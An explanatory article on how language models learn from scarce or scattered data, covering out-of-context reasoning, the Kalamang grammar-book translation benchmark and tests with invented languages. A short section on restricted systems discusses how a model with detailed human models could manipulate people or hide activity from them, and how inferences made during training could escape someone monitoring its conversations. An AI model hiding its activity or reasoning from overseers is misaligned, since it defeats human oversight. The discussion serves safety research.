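# How language models learn new languages and unstated facts from little or scattered data

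## What it means for a model to learn from little or scattered data

Data efficiency is how little evidence a learner needs to reach a correct conclusion, given what it already knows. Research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, examines it in two settings. In the first, the evidence is scarce but sits in one place. For example, some models can translate Kalamang, a language that barely appears in their training data, when given a grammar book. In the second, a model works out a latent fact, which no single training document or prompt states but the data taken together imply. There may be plenty of evidence for such a fact, but each piece reveals almost nothing. For example, some models can identify an unnamed city after seeing only its distances from known cities.

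### How a language model learns and answers

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a training algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in documents from across the internet. Predicting well requires knowledge of spelling, grammar and many facts, and the model stores what it learns of these in its weights.

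Finetuning is training a model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Experimenters also use it to teach a model an invented fact, which cannot have been in its earlier training data, and then see how the model uses it.

A token is a piece of text, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. Rare or unfamiliar words break up into smaller tokens, so a model can read and write words from a language that was absent from its training because they are made of fragments it has already seen.

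The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it produces an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the training data, and gives a size of one million tokens for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2. At 3.5 characters a token, that is several thick books, so a grammar fits easily. But the model may not use all of it well, because accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

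In-context learning is a model's use of material in its prompt without any change to its weights. A model given five made-up words and their meanings can use them in its next sentence, but not in a new conversation that doesn't include them. Finetuning changes the weights by training the model on examples, so the model can use what it learned in later conversations where the examples don't appear.

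To produce one token, the model runs the text in its window through its layers once, in order. This forward pass yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can do only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on questions that require several linked steps. They found that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of steps.

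A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Each step in this chain of thought becomes input for the passes that follow. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube" and then justified that answer line by line. A model that wrote out its reasoning first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes accuracy on mathematics problems rising from around 20% to over 80% when researchers just asked for the steps.

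### Out-of-context reasoning

Evans (2026), in the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window. The window includes the model's own output, so the definition excludes cases where the model writes out a chain of thought or the prompt contains a worked solution.

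The primer's example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model allowed to show its steps will write that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won that year, then answer "Cela", and anyone can check each step. A model told to answer immediately can give only the name. If the name is right, the model has presumably combined the two facts inside a forward pass, where readers can't check the steps.

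The word "presumably" matters because the whole answer might have been in the model's training data. Evans concedes that researchers often do not know whether it was. They can choose questions that hardly anyone would have written down, and a question that pairs a pop singer's birth year with a literature prize is probably one of them. A right answer to a more natural question is much weaker evidence that the model combined the facts itself.

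The Swift question shows the deductive form of out-of-context reasoning, in which the model combines facts it already has. It is a two-hop question, meaning that the answer requires two facts linked by an item that does not appear in the question. Researchers call this item the bridge entity, and here it is the year 1989.

In the inductive form, the model has to find a hidden pattern from many examples that the pattern produced, rather than join two stated facts. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. Given a latent fact *z*, one process, φ_T(*z*), generates the training documents *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ, each of which depends on *z* but is only an indirect observation of it. A second process, φ_E(*z*), generates test questions that look quite different from the training documents and that a model can answer well only if it has learned *z*. None of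 the training documents appears in the test prompt. If *z* is the identity of a city, the documents might give distances and the questions might be about the local food.

The last condition makes the inductive form narrower than the general definition, which requires only that the model reason without writing out the steps. The facts can be in the prompt or elsewhere. Evans therefore counts working out 28 × (84 − (34 + (99 × 576))) with no intermediate steps as out-of-context reasoning, even though every number is in the prompt. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, the observations must also be absent from the prompt.

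The two forms may also differ in timing. Evans assumes that the model joins the facts in the forward pass, after someone asks the Swift question. In some inductive cases, part of the reasoning could happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent its data. The inference would then be largely complete before anyone asks a question, so someone monitoring the model's conversations would miss it.

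### Evidence, prior knowledge and computation

A statement such as "the model learned the language from one book" describes only the data the model was given. A full claim about data efficiency would also describe what the model had already learned before it was given the book and how much computation it could use to learn from it.

AI researchers have long argued for separating evidence from prior knowledge. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, and argues that any measure of it must control for "priors" (what the system starts with) and "experience" (what it gets to practise on). A system with unlimited priors or experience can show high skill at any number of tasks and still generalise poorly to new ones.

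Language models are pretrained on a great deal of text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 3, trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, to a 13-year-old child, who may have encountered about 100 million words. A token is shorter than a word on average, but the ratio is still roughly 100,000 to one. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on transcripts of what individual children hear, calls this the "data gap". The same model can therefore learn very inefficiently in pretraining and still learn from little data afterwards, and the pretraining probably explains much of that later efficiency. A model given its first grammar of an unfamiliar language has usually already been trained on text about verbs, suffixes and word order in many other languages.

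What a model can learn from data depends partly on its computing power, which is easy to overlook. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. Under such measures, the order of the data doesn't affect how much information they hold, yet language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. The paper proposes replacing these measures with epiplexity, which counts only the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from the data. Whatever that observer cannot distinguish from noise is counted separately, as time-bounded entropy. How the information is divided between the two depends on both the observer and the data.

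One of their examples shows how much prior knowledge alone can matter. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits that looks like a record of coin tosses. Suppose two people have the program and the same million bits of its output, but only one has the seed. That person can predict the next bit with certainty. If the generator is strong, the other person has no practical way to do noticeably better than guessing, even with a million more bits.

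Unlimited computation would change the result again, because the second reader could try every possible seed until one reproduced the string. A 128-bit seed could require up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3 × 10³⁸. That is too many for any real computer, but not for the ideal observer of classical theory. Cryptographers design these generators to hide their pattern. Ordinary documents mostly aren't written to hide theirs, so the structure in text and measurements should be far easier to find, though how much easier has to be determined by experiment.

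### Restricted systems

This matters to anyone who wants an AI system *not* to know something. Developers already filter training data for this purpose, and Bengio and colleagues mention removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In a restricted system, developers go further and deliberately leave a whole subject out of both the training data and the inputs.

A model could learn about human beings from scattered data. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that works without "human models", meaning learned models of human preferences, or of human thought and behaviour more broadly. They imagine asking a powerful system to design a city's mass transit network. The engineers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about people,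 a design that looks good probably is good. But if it also knows in detail what people approve of, the design may look good because of that knowledge, so human inspection is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation, because a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to hide activity from them or exploit their mistakes.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard these arguments as decisive. Human preferences are a rich source of information about what would be useful, so a system without them is harder to put to work. The more relevant difficulty here is that a subject is hard to remove cleanly. The specification of a transit network, for example, can hardly avoid information about the people who will ride it, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Kumar and Garrabrant claim that a task can look unrelated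 to people and still reveal something about why people wanted it done.

Treutlein and colleagues raise the same difficulty for a single dangerous fact. A developer might delete every document that states the fact but leave implicit evidence of it elsewhere, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Guessing how much the remaining data reveals is harder than deleting the explicit statements, and the guess depends on what the developer assumes about the model that will learn from the data.

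The worst-case assumption is that the system will draw every conclusion its data can support, however much computation that takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, described such a reasoner in a 2008 essay, *That Alien Message*. In the essay, people on Earth receive a transmission from space at one bit per second. Within about five hours they notice that it has begun to roughly repeat itself, and they start to work out its format from such regularities. Yudkowsky then says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A designer who plans for a reasoner like this has to treat any trace of the forbidden subject as revealing it, and if Kumar and Garrabrant are right about leakage, there may be little useful data left to train on.

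A computational physicist who writes as titotal has argued that the falling-apple passage is wrong or at least misleading. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the common and often unspoken assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded.

The realistic assumption is that a system will infer roughly what comparable systems have inferred from comparable evidence, with some margin for improvement. This assumption lets the designer keep far more data, but the restriction is then only as reliable as the designer's estimate of what the system can infer, and an estimate based on one generation of models may be too low for the next. To make that estimate, the designer needs measurements of what models have inferred, how many examples they had, what they already knew, and whether they could reason in writing.

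## Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

The best-known measurement of this kind is Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) in which a model gets a grammar of Kalamang in its prompt and translates sentences between Kalamang and English. Kalamang is a Papuan language with about 130 speakers, most of whom live on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in eastern Indonesia. The linguist Eline Visser published the grammar in 2022 and worked with Garrett Tanzer and three other researchers on the benchmark.

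### The benchmark

Most languages are unsuitable for such a test because nobody knows how much text in them a model has already been trained on. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, a newsletter article about the benchmark, more than 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have usable text on the web. Most models have probably been trained on a little text from nearly all of those 1,500. Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, is almost absent from the web. It also has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't translate it well by treating it as a dialect of a language it already knows. It is written in the Latin alphabet, which models process easily.

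The materials are a word list, some parallel sentences (sentences paired with their translations) and the grammar, which is roughly what a person would want for learning a language on their own. The version that Aycock, Stap and colleagues prepared for *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) has a word list of 3,813 entries, 400 parallel sentences, and a 500-page grammar that contains another 1,239 parallel sentences.

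Visser wrote the grammar to describe Kalamang to other linguists, and it makes a poor textbook. Its example sentences have three lines: the Kalamang, a word-by-word analysis called a gloss, and a translation. In one example, the Kalamang is *bal se sor=at koraru*, the gloss is "dog IAM fish=OBJ bite", and the translation is "The dog has bitten the fish." The capitals are grammatical labels. OBJ shows that the ending *-at* marks the fish as the object of the verb, and IAM labels *se*, which means roughly "already".

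There are only 50 test sentences in each direction, and most are short. "The beach at Kambur is long" is a typical one.

The benchmark scores translations automatically with chrF, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short runs of characters, on a scale from 0 to 100. A variant called chrF++ also counts shared words and word pairs, which makes it somewhat more sensitive to word order. Even useless translations score above zero on both metrics, because any two English sentences share some letters. When Aycock and colleagues gave a model no Kalamang material, it translated a sentence about a man with kidney disease as "You are very kind." Answers like this averaged 12.7 chrF++, so a score in the low teens means the model can barely translate Kalamang.

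### Gemini 1.5 and the human learner

A learner with only these materials can't be expected to match a native speaker, the usual standard in a translation test, so Tanzer also learned Kalamang to provide a human baseline. According to NLP News, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and then spent several weeks translating the test sentences, using the parallel sentences and the internet for reference. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the human score as 57.0 chrF from English into Kalamang, against 45.8 for a language model. Every model in the original study scored below the human, and Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest.

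That changed in February 2024, when Google launched Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window of a million tokens could hold the entire grammar. Earlier models had to read it in extracts. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, drew special attention to "In context language learning from a single grammar book!" In its technical report, Google estimated that the model learned to translate into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". Google also reasoned that Kalamang has so few speakers that it is virtually absent from the web, so the model must have relied on its prompt and not on anything stored in its weights.

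One sceptic on X asked whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had done so. According to Aycock and colleagues, Google's team had asked the human learner to rate the model's translations as well as the learner's own. The learner was not fluent in Kalamang and was being compared with the model.

Later writers disagree about whether Gemini matched the human or beat them. NLP News calls the result "close to human-level". Shaw and colleagues call it better than human, based on chrF scores for translation into Kalamang of 59.1 for Gemini and 57.0 for the person. That 2.1-point gap is too small to settle the matter, since Aycock and colleagues cite research suggesting that two systems must differ by about 3 chrF points before nine in ten human judges agree on which is better. Shaw and colleagues also reran the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They report its score as 56.6 in their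 text, just below the human score, and as 58.2 in their results table, just above it. The second figure has a standard deviation of 3.0. These results support only the modest claim that the models did about as well as one human learner at translating into Kalamang, as measured by one automatic score.

Even that comparison isn't quite fair. Aycock and colleagues point out that a person can learn from the test sentences while working through them. By the fortieth sentence, Tanzer had seen 39 others, while the model translates each one without having seen the rest.

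Shaw and colleagues made a more careful comparison using Kanuri. About 9.7 million people speak it in Nigeria and neighbouring countries, but little of it exists in digital form. The team scanned an undigitized 373-page grammar from 1981 and corrected the scan by hand. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri then translated 102 English sentences using the grammar and a dictionary, and GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences. Native speakers translated both sets back into English. An English speaker compared each result with one produced from a native speaker's Kanuri translation, and chose whichever was closer to the original meaning.

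The linguist scored 27 on a scale where 100 would mean that the judge chose the translations as often as the native speaker's. GPT-4.1 scored 29 with a dictionary and parallel sentences, and 21 with a dictionary and the full grammar. The standard deviations are six or seven points, so these scores don't establish a ranking. The linguist and GPT-4.1 again performed about equally, but "human level" in these studies means the level of a beginner with a reference book, and both translated badly. For example, one sentence advised keeping away from people who shout in public. GPT-4.1 translated it into Kanuri, and when a native speaker translated it back, it was about someone who keeps investigating where meetings are held.

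### Which part of the book helped

A grammar book explains rules and also gives translated sentences, so a model that improves after reading one might have learned the rules or might have copied words and patterns from the sentences. Aycock and colleagues used the book's formatting to separate the example sentences and translated words and phrases, which came to 18,300 tokens (roughly words), from the remaining 81,300 tokens of explanation. They also made two tidier lists of the example sentences, one with glosses and one without.

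Aycock and colleagues mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is cheaper than the Pro model in Google's announcement. They merged the benchmark's two small test sets into one set of 100 sentences, tested translation in both directions, and scored the results with chrF++. Their scores therefore can't be compared with the chrF scores of 57 and 59 above. The table gives their main results.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
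|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's examples as printed | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Tidied examples with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Tidied examples without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Retrieved examples, five per word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 extra sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

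The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the printed examples, but only 0.7 points higher than the tidied examples with glosses. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models effectively use grammatical explanations when they translate. They advise people who document rare languages to collect parallel sentences, at least if machine translation is the goal.

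For the prompt of retrieved examples, a program took each word in the sentence to be translated, found the five sentences among the book's examples with the longest matching string of characters, and put only those in the prompt. With about 800 tokens, Gemini scored 38.9 translating into Kalamang, well above its score with the full book. The token count understates the evidence, though, because the program chose from more than a thousand sentences and did the searching that the model would otherwise have had to do.

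Aycock and colleagues also tried finetuning a model on the book's example sentences, which removed the need for a long prompt. They used the 1.3-billion-weight version of NLLB, a translation model that Meta built for 200 languages, and the finetuning took an hour on a single graphics processor. The small model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, practically the same as Gemini with the entire grammar, and 28.6 into English, nearly six points behind Gemini. Adding the 400 extra sentences to its training raised its scores to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English. Finetuning Gemini itself on the same book examples worked much worse. It scored about 20 in each direction, perhaps because Google had already trained it so heavily to follow instructions.

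A small translation model can come this close, which suggests that most of the useful evidence was in the sentences. The two models may still have learned different things from them.

### What the explanations contributed

With the explanations alone, Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 11.0 to 22.6. This gain may have come from vocabulary rather than grammar, because the explanations contain many Kalamang words. A passage about endings, for instance, mentions that *lenget*, "villager", comes from *leng*, "village". Aycock and colleagues found that the explanatory text contains 35% of the distinct Kalamang words in the reference translations, not far below the 41% in the printed examples.

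Vocabulary alone is enough for a fairly good score on this test. A simple program that replaced each English word with a dictionary entry, using no model and no grammar, scored 18.9 when translating into Kalamang. Gemini scored 29.1 with only the word list, 6.5 points more than with 81,300 tokens of explanation. So the doubling from 11.0 to 22.6 could come largely from words that Gemini learned from the explanation.

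Aycock and colleagues support this argument statistically by comparing scores across 17 prompts with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in each prompt. That share accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. On this view, the whole book leads to better translations than its examples alone only because it contains a few more of the needed words.

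Their own results suggest that this is too simple. The full list of tidied examples without glosses and the retrieved examples cover the same share of the Kalamang vocabulary, 46.3%, because the retrieved sentences, taken over the whole test, include every useful word in the list. Yet Gemini scored 26.6 with the full list and 38.9 with the retrieved examples. The most likely reason is that it used a handful of relevant sentences better than the same sentences scattered through a long list. If so, it may also have failed to apply rules in the explanations because it didn't find them, since the rule needed for a particular sentence might take up one paragraph in 81,300 tokens. Aycock and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not retrieve the relevant explanations for each sentence, as they did with examples.

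Adding glosses to the tidied examples raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7. The vocabulary count fell, probably because glossed text splits words into parts, so that *sor=at* no longer matches *sorat*. A gloss is partly a dictionary, since it matches each Kalamang word to an English one, but it is also a linguist's grammatical analysis in shorthand. The label OBJ, repeated over hundreds of sentences, gives information about how Kalamang marks objects. Aycock and colleagues count the glosses as part of the examples. One could equally say that Gemini benefited from grammatical information when it came in small pieces attached to sentences, and that the book's prose added little to what the labels had already supplied.

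The glosses made no difference to translation into English (33.1 without them and 32.8 with them). *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), which is sceptical of the one-book claim, offers a reason why the two directions might differ. A model can already write English, so once it has the meanings of the words it can usually form a sensible sentence. Given "dog", "fish" and "bite", it needs almost no information about how Kalamang marks an object. To write Kalamang, it has to produce the right ending itself, which it can't get from English.

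The finding that explanations add little also holds in other languages. Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some degree, on a standard test of 1,012 sentences. The Nepali grammar had almost no effect on the score. The whole Guarani grammar lowered the score for translating into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while its examples alone lowered it only to 25.8. Shaw and colleagues describe a study by Hus and Anastasopoulos that tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages. In all but three cases, the model translated better with a dictionary and the grammar's example sentences than when it also had the whole book.

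Translation may also be the wrong task for detecting grammatical knowledge, so Aycock and colleagues tried two others. In one, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with two neighbouring words swapped, two random words swapped, or all the words shuffled. In the other, it had to write the gloss for a new sentence. For both tasks, the researchers added a different kind of grammatical text, a long descriptive prompt made from the Kalamang and English entries in Grambank. This database lists language features, such as Kalamang's lack of a definite article, in a uniform format.

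This description helped slightly. Adding it to the book's examples gave the best overall results at spotting the real sentence, up to 3 percentage points better than the examples alone. In glossing, it raised the share of correctly analysed word parts from 45.4% to 46.1%, on a test of only 447 words. The book's own explanations did badly even on these tasks. In glossing, they scored 21.0% on their own, and the whole book scored 40.1%, lower than its examples alone. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information for suitable tasks if it comes in a useful form. This is plausible, but the improvements they found were small.

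### Weaknesses of the test

Overlap scores measure how closely an answer resembles one reference translation, so a correct answer in different words loses points, and a wrong answer can gain them by containing the right names. For the sentence about kidney disease, Gemini with the book's examples wrote "He is sick", which is vague but correct. With the whole book it wrote "He/She is not sick", which reverses the meaning but shares most of its letters with the first answer. The "He/She" reflects the source, because reference grammars write "he/she" where a language has a single pronoun for both. None of the researchers on that team speaks Kalamang, so they could read only the translations into English and had to rely on the automatic score for translations into Kalamang.

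The sentences are also easy. To find out how high a score could go, Aycock and colleagues used Google Translate to put the English test sentences into four major European languages, then asked Gemini to translate those with no help. It scored 67.1 with German, while its best Kalamang score, using all the materials the researchers could supply, was 46.6. Even on simple material, these models translate Kalamang much worse than a language they have properly learned.

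The source of the test sentences may also matter. They come from Visser's Kalamang dictionary, and Visser also wrote the grammar. Sentences from one person's fieldwork are likely to share topics and phrasing. In the Kanuri study, GPT-4.1 scored up to 58 chrF on Kalamang but about 19 on new Kanuri sentences that the team composed from dictionary words. Using simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook raised the score to 33, so difficulty explains part of the difference. The rest could come from the language, the book, or how closely the test sentences resemble the book, and the results can't be used to separate these.

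The models may have seen Kalamang in training, even though few people speak it. The dictionary's sentences, including the test sentences, have been on a public website since November 2020 and have also been on the code-sharing site GitHub. Aycock and colleagues mention this but argue that it doesn't affect their results, because a model with no material in its prompt scores at the floor. This is a good argument against simple memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answers could have produced them. It is a weaker argument against partial knowledge of Kalamang, which a model might be able to use only when the prompt includes a grammar. The results neither show that this happened nor fully rule it out. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing a language for the test.

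Even a model that has never seen Kalamang may already know some of its words, because Kalamang speakers live in Indonesia and borrow words from Indonesian. This knowledge misled Gemini in one test sentence, where *Camat* is a person's name. Gemini translated it as "District Officer", both with the whole book and with the explanations alone, because that is what the word means in Indonesian. Elsewhere, knowing the borrowed words must help.

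### Scores from newer models

In two years, models have not clearly improved at translating Kalamang unaided. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) asked three models to translate Kalamang into English with no reference material. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 chrF++, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 11.3. These scores can't be compared exactly with Gemini 1.5 Flash's 12.7 because the test set is different (500 sentences from the grammar book), but all four are about what a model would score without knowing the language. If the newer models had learned much Kalamang from the web, at least one of them would probably have scored higher.

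When Ravikumar and colleagues added sections of the grammar to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 11.3 to 27.8. With a set of rules that a model had extracted from the book, the score was 25.3. This is not clear evidence for the value of explanations, because the rules came with textual descriptions and so have the same vocabulary problem. The test sentences also come from the book, so some may have been in the sections added to the prompt, unless the researchers removed them.

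Results from Kalamang may not generalise to other languages. The same study also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on Mandan, a critically endangered language of North Dakota in which one word can express what takes a phrase in English. The model scored 10.5 with no help and only 11.2 with sections of a Mandan grammar. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar in the prompt helps most when a model doesn't already know the language, but Mandan doesn't fit this, because the model's score without help was even lower there than in Kalamang. The variety of Mandan words may explain the result better. In the Mandan sentences they extracted, 64% of the words were distinct, against 36% in the Kalamang ones. Because Mandan words are long and seldom repeat, a book's examples will rarely contain the exact word that a new sentence needs. A model would have to build that word from rules, and Aycock and colleagues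 found no sign that models do this well.

Results from 2025 on the original test mostly fit the earlier pattern. Shaw and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 chrF translating into Kalamang with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the parallel sentences raised the score by 1.5 points, half a standard deviation. The 44.7 with the grammar alone is impressive, but that prompt may have included the examples printed in the book, as the grammar prompt in their Kanuri experiments did. If so, the score is weak evidence of how much the explanations help on their own.

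Meta's *Llama 4* page gives scores for two models, which translated no better with the whole book than with half of it, and possibly a little worse. When translating into Kalamang, the larger model, Maverick, scored 54.0 with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. The smaller model, Scout, scored 42.2 and 39.7. Both models' scores for translating into English barely changed.

Much smaller models can do part of the task. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model with 8 billion weights generate question-and-answer conversations about the book, which they count as 484,000 tokens. They used these conversations to train a compact memory that the model could load in place of the text. With this memory, the model scored 11 chrF points higher when translating into English than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt. But it scored no higher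 than it did with a well-chosen selection of passages in its prompt, which again suggests that the useful evidence takes up a small part of the book.

Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, trained another 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3, on exercises it had generated from the grammar and the example sentences. With neither source in the prompt, its chrF score for translation into English rose from 15.9 to 24.5. The model still did better when it could consult the material directly.

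In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of material helped a model half that size, which they had trained on other languages to use such material. With dictionary entries, parallel sentences and two passages of grammar, the model scored 34.6 chrF when translating into Kalamang. They then repeated the training and the test, leaving out one component each time. The score fell to 26.3 without the dictionary, to 27.3 without the sentences, and only to 33.2 without the grammar. This is a weak test of how much a grammar can help, because the model saw only two passages, picked by matching strings of characters. Still, grammatical explanation also helped least in Aycock and colleagues' experiments, although there the example sentences mostly helped more than the word list.

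All the scores for models given the book come from models released by mid-2025. The best systems of late 2026 handle long texts and multi-step problems far better, and they may get more out of the book's explanations than Gemini 1.5 Flash did.

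## Controlled tests with invented languages and training to use a grammar

There are two likely reasons why the explanations in the Kalamang grammar helped so little. Models may be bad at applying grammatical rules, or they may apply rules well enough but fail to find and interpret them in a long book written for linguists. These are hard to tell apart with a real language, so researchers have tested models on languages that they or their software invented.

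If a program generates a new vocabulary for each test, the language can't have appeared in any model's training data. The program can also produce the correct translation of each sentence, so researchers can count right answers instead of estimating quality from the letters a translation shares with a reference. They can also change one property at a time, such as the alphabet or the word order, whereas a real language like Kalamang differs from English in many ways.

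Disguising an existing language achieves some of this with less work. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used a cipher to scramble the words of artificial languages, and could produce fresh material by scrambling them again. They gave models dictionary entries and either passages from a grammar or only the translated examples from those passages. According to a summary by Šnajdr and colleagues, models showed a measurable ability to learn from the explanations, and finetuning on written reasoning greatly improved it, but the improvement carried over poorly to complex grammar.

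### Translating with a formal grammar

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) removed the difficulty of interpreting prose by replacing the grammar book with a synchronous context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a sentence in two languages at the same time. Each rule has the form A → ⟨B C, D E⟩, where B C is the expansion of the symbol A in one language and D E is its expansion in the other. "Context-free" means that a rule for A applies regardless of what surrounds A.

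Five rules are enough for a small piece of English and Japanese:

- S → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩
- VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩
- NP → ⟨I, *watashi wa*⟩
- NP → ⟨the box, *hako wo*⟩
- VB → ⟨open, *akemasu*⟩

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and VB for a verb. To translate "I open the box", a reader first splits it into the noun phrase "I" and the verb phrase "open the box". The first rule keeps those two parts in the same order. The second puts the Japanese verb after its object, and the last three supply the words, giving *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*.

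The grammars in the experiment work the same way but have randomly generated words. One prompt asks for a translation of *sirlob rofxew livhuj*. Under the grammar's rules, these words become *zatpuj*, *tuvrol* and *vacfaq* respectively. The second language puts the object first and the subject last, so the correct translation is *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*. The model receives the whole grammar and the sentence, with no example translations, and it may write out its reasoning. Its answer counts as correct only if every word is right and in the right place.

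The table shows how two OpenAI models from August 2025 did as the grammar grew. It also gives their scores on chrF++, the overlap measure that researchers used for Kalamang.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exactly right | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5-mini, exactly right | GPT-5-mini, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 99.8 | 97.5% | 99.7 |
| 117 | 97.9% | 99.8 | 94.6% | 99.4 |
| 837 | 91.2% | 99.2 | 57.5% | 94.0 |
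| 4,037 | 75.0% | 97.0 | 8.3% | 65.3 |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 90.9 | 1.3% | 44.3 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were nearly perfect with a small grammar, but with about 8,000 rules, GPT-5 got half the sentences right and GPT-5-mini got almost none. Petty and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of many rules and applying them correctly.

Most of those rules are probably dictionary entries, though. The grammar that Petty and colleagues print in full has 57 rules. Only 26 of them describe sentence structure, and 20 of the rest introduce nouns, names, verbs and adjectives. Adding 80, 800, 4,000 or 8,000 such words to the other 37 rules gives the sizes of the larger grammars. If the researchers built them that way, the structure never became more complicated, and the models failed because they couldn't reliably look up words in a very long list. Most of GPT-5's errors were choosing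 the wrong word from the target language, leaving a word untranslated or omitting one, which fits this explanation.

Longer sentences were also harder to translate. GPT-5 correctly translated 95% of sentences with about five words and 73% of those with about 36. Some drop in accuracy was inevitable, because each extra word is another chance to make a mistake.

### Word order, agreement and script

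Unfamiliar word order lowered GPT-5's accuracy only slightly. With a 46-rule grammar, it got 99.6% of sentences right when both languages used English's subject-verb-object order. It got 98.3% right when the second language used the reverse, object-verb-subject, which is the usual order in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. With 8,026 rules, the figures were 24.6% and 20.8%. Both are well below the 48.7% in the table for a grammar of almost the same size, so the percentages evidently depend on details of each set of grammars and are safer to compare within a single experiment.

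Petty and colleagues' full results show that word order has a negligible effect only on the stronger models, although they describe the effect as negligible overall. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the family, got 89.2% right with the small grammar when the order stayed the same, but only 8.3% when it was reversed. Even with the order reversed, it chose the right set of words about 80% of the time, so it had used the grammar to look up words and mostly ignored the rules about order. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* asked models to rewrite English sentences to fit a stated grammar. It also found large differences between models, and models did better on common grammatical patterns than on rare ones. In early trials, models struggled to apply the whole specification at once, so the researchers had them change one feature at a time.

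Agreement, where a verb changes form to match its subject ("I walk", "she walks"), seemed to cause far more trouble. With 25 rules, GPT-5 got 99.6% right when neither language had agreement, and between 40% and 45% when one or both did. There is a specific reason for doubt about these lower figures, and they may not mean much until the test itself is checked.

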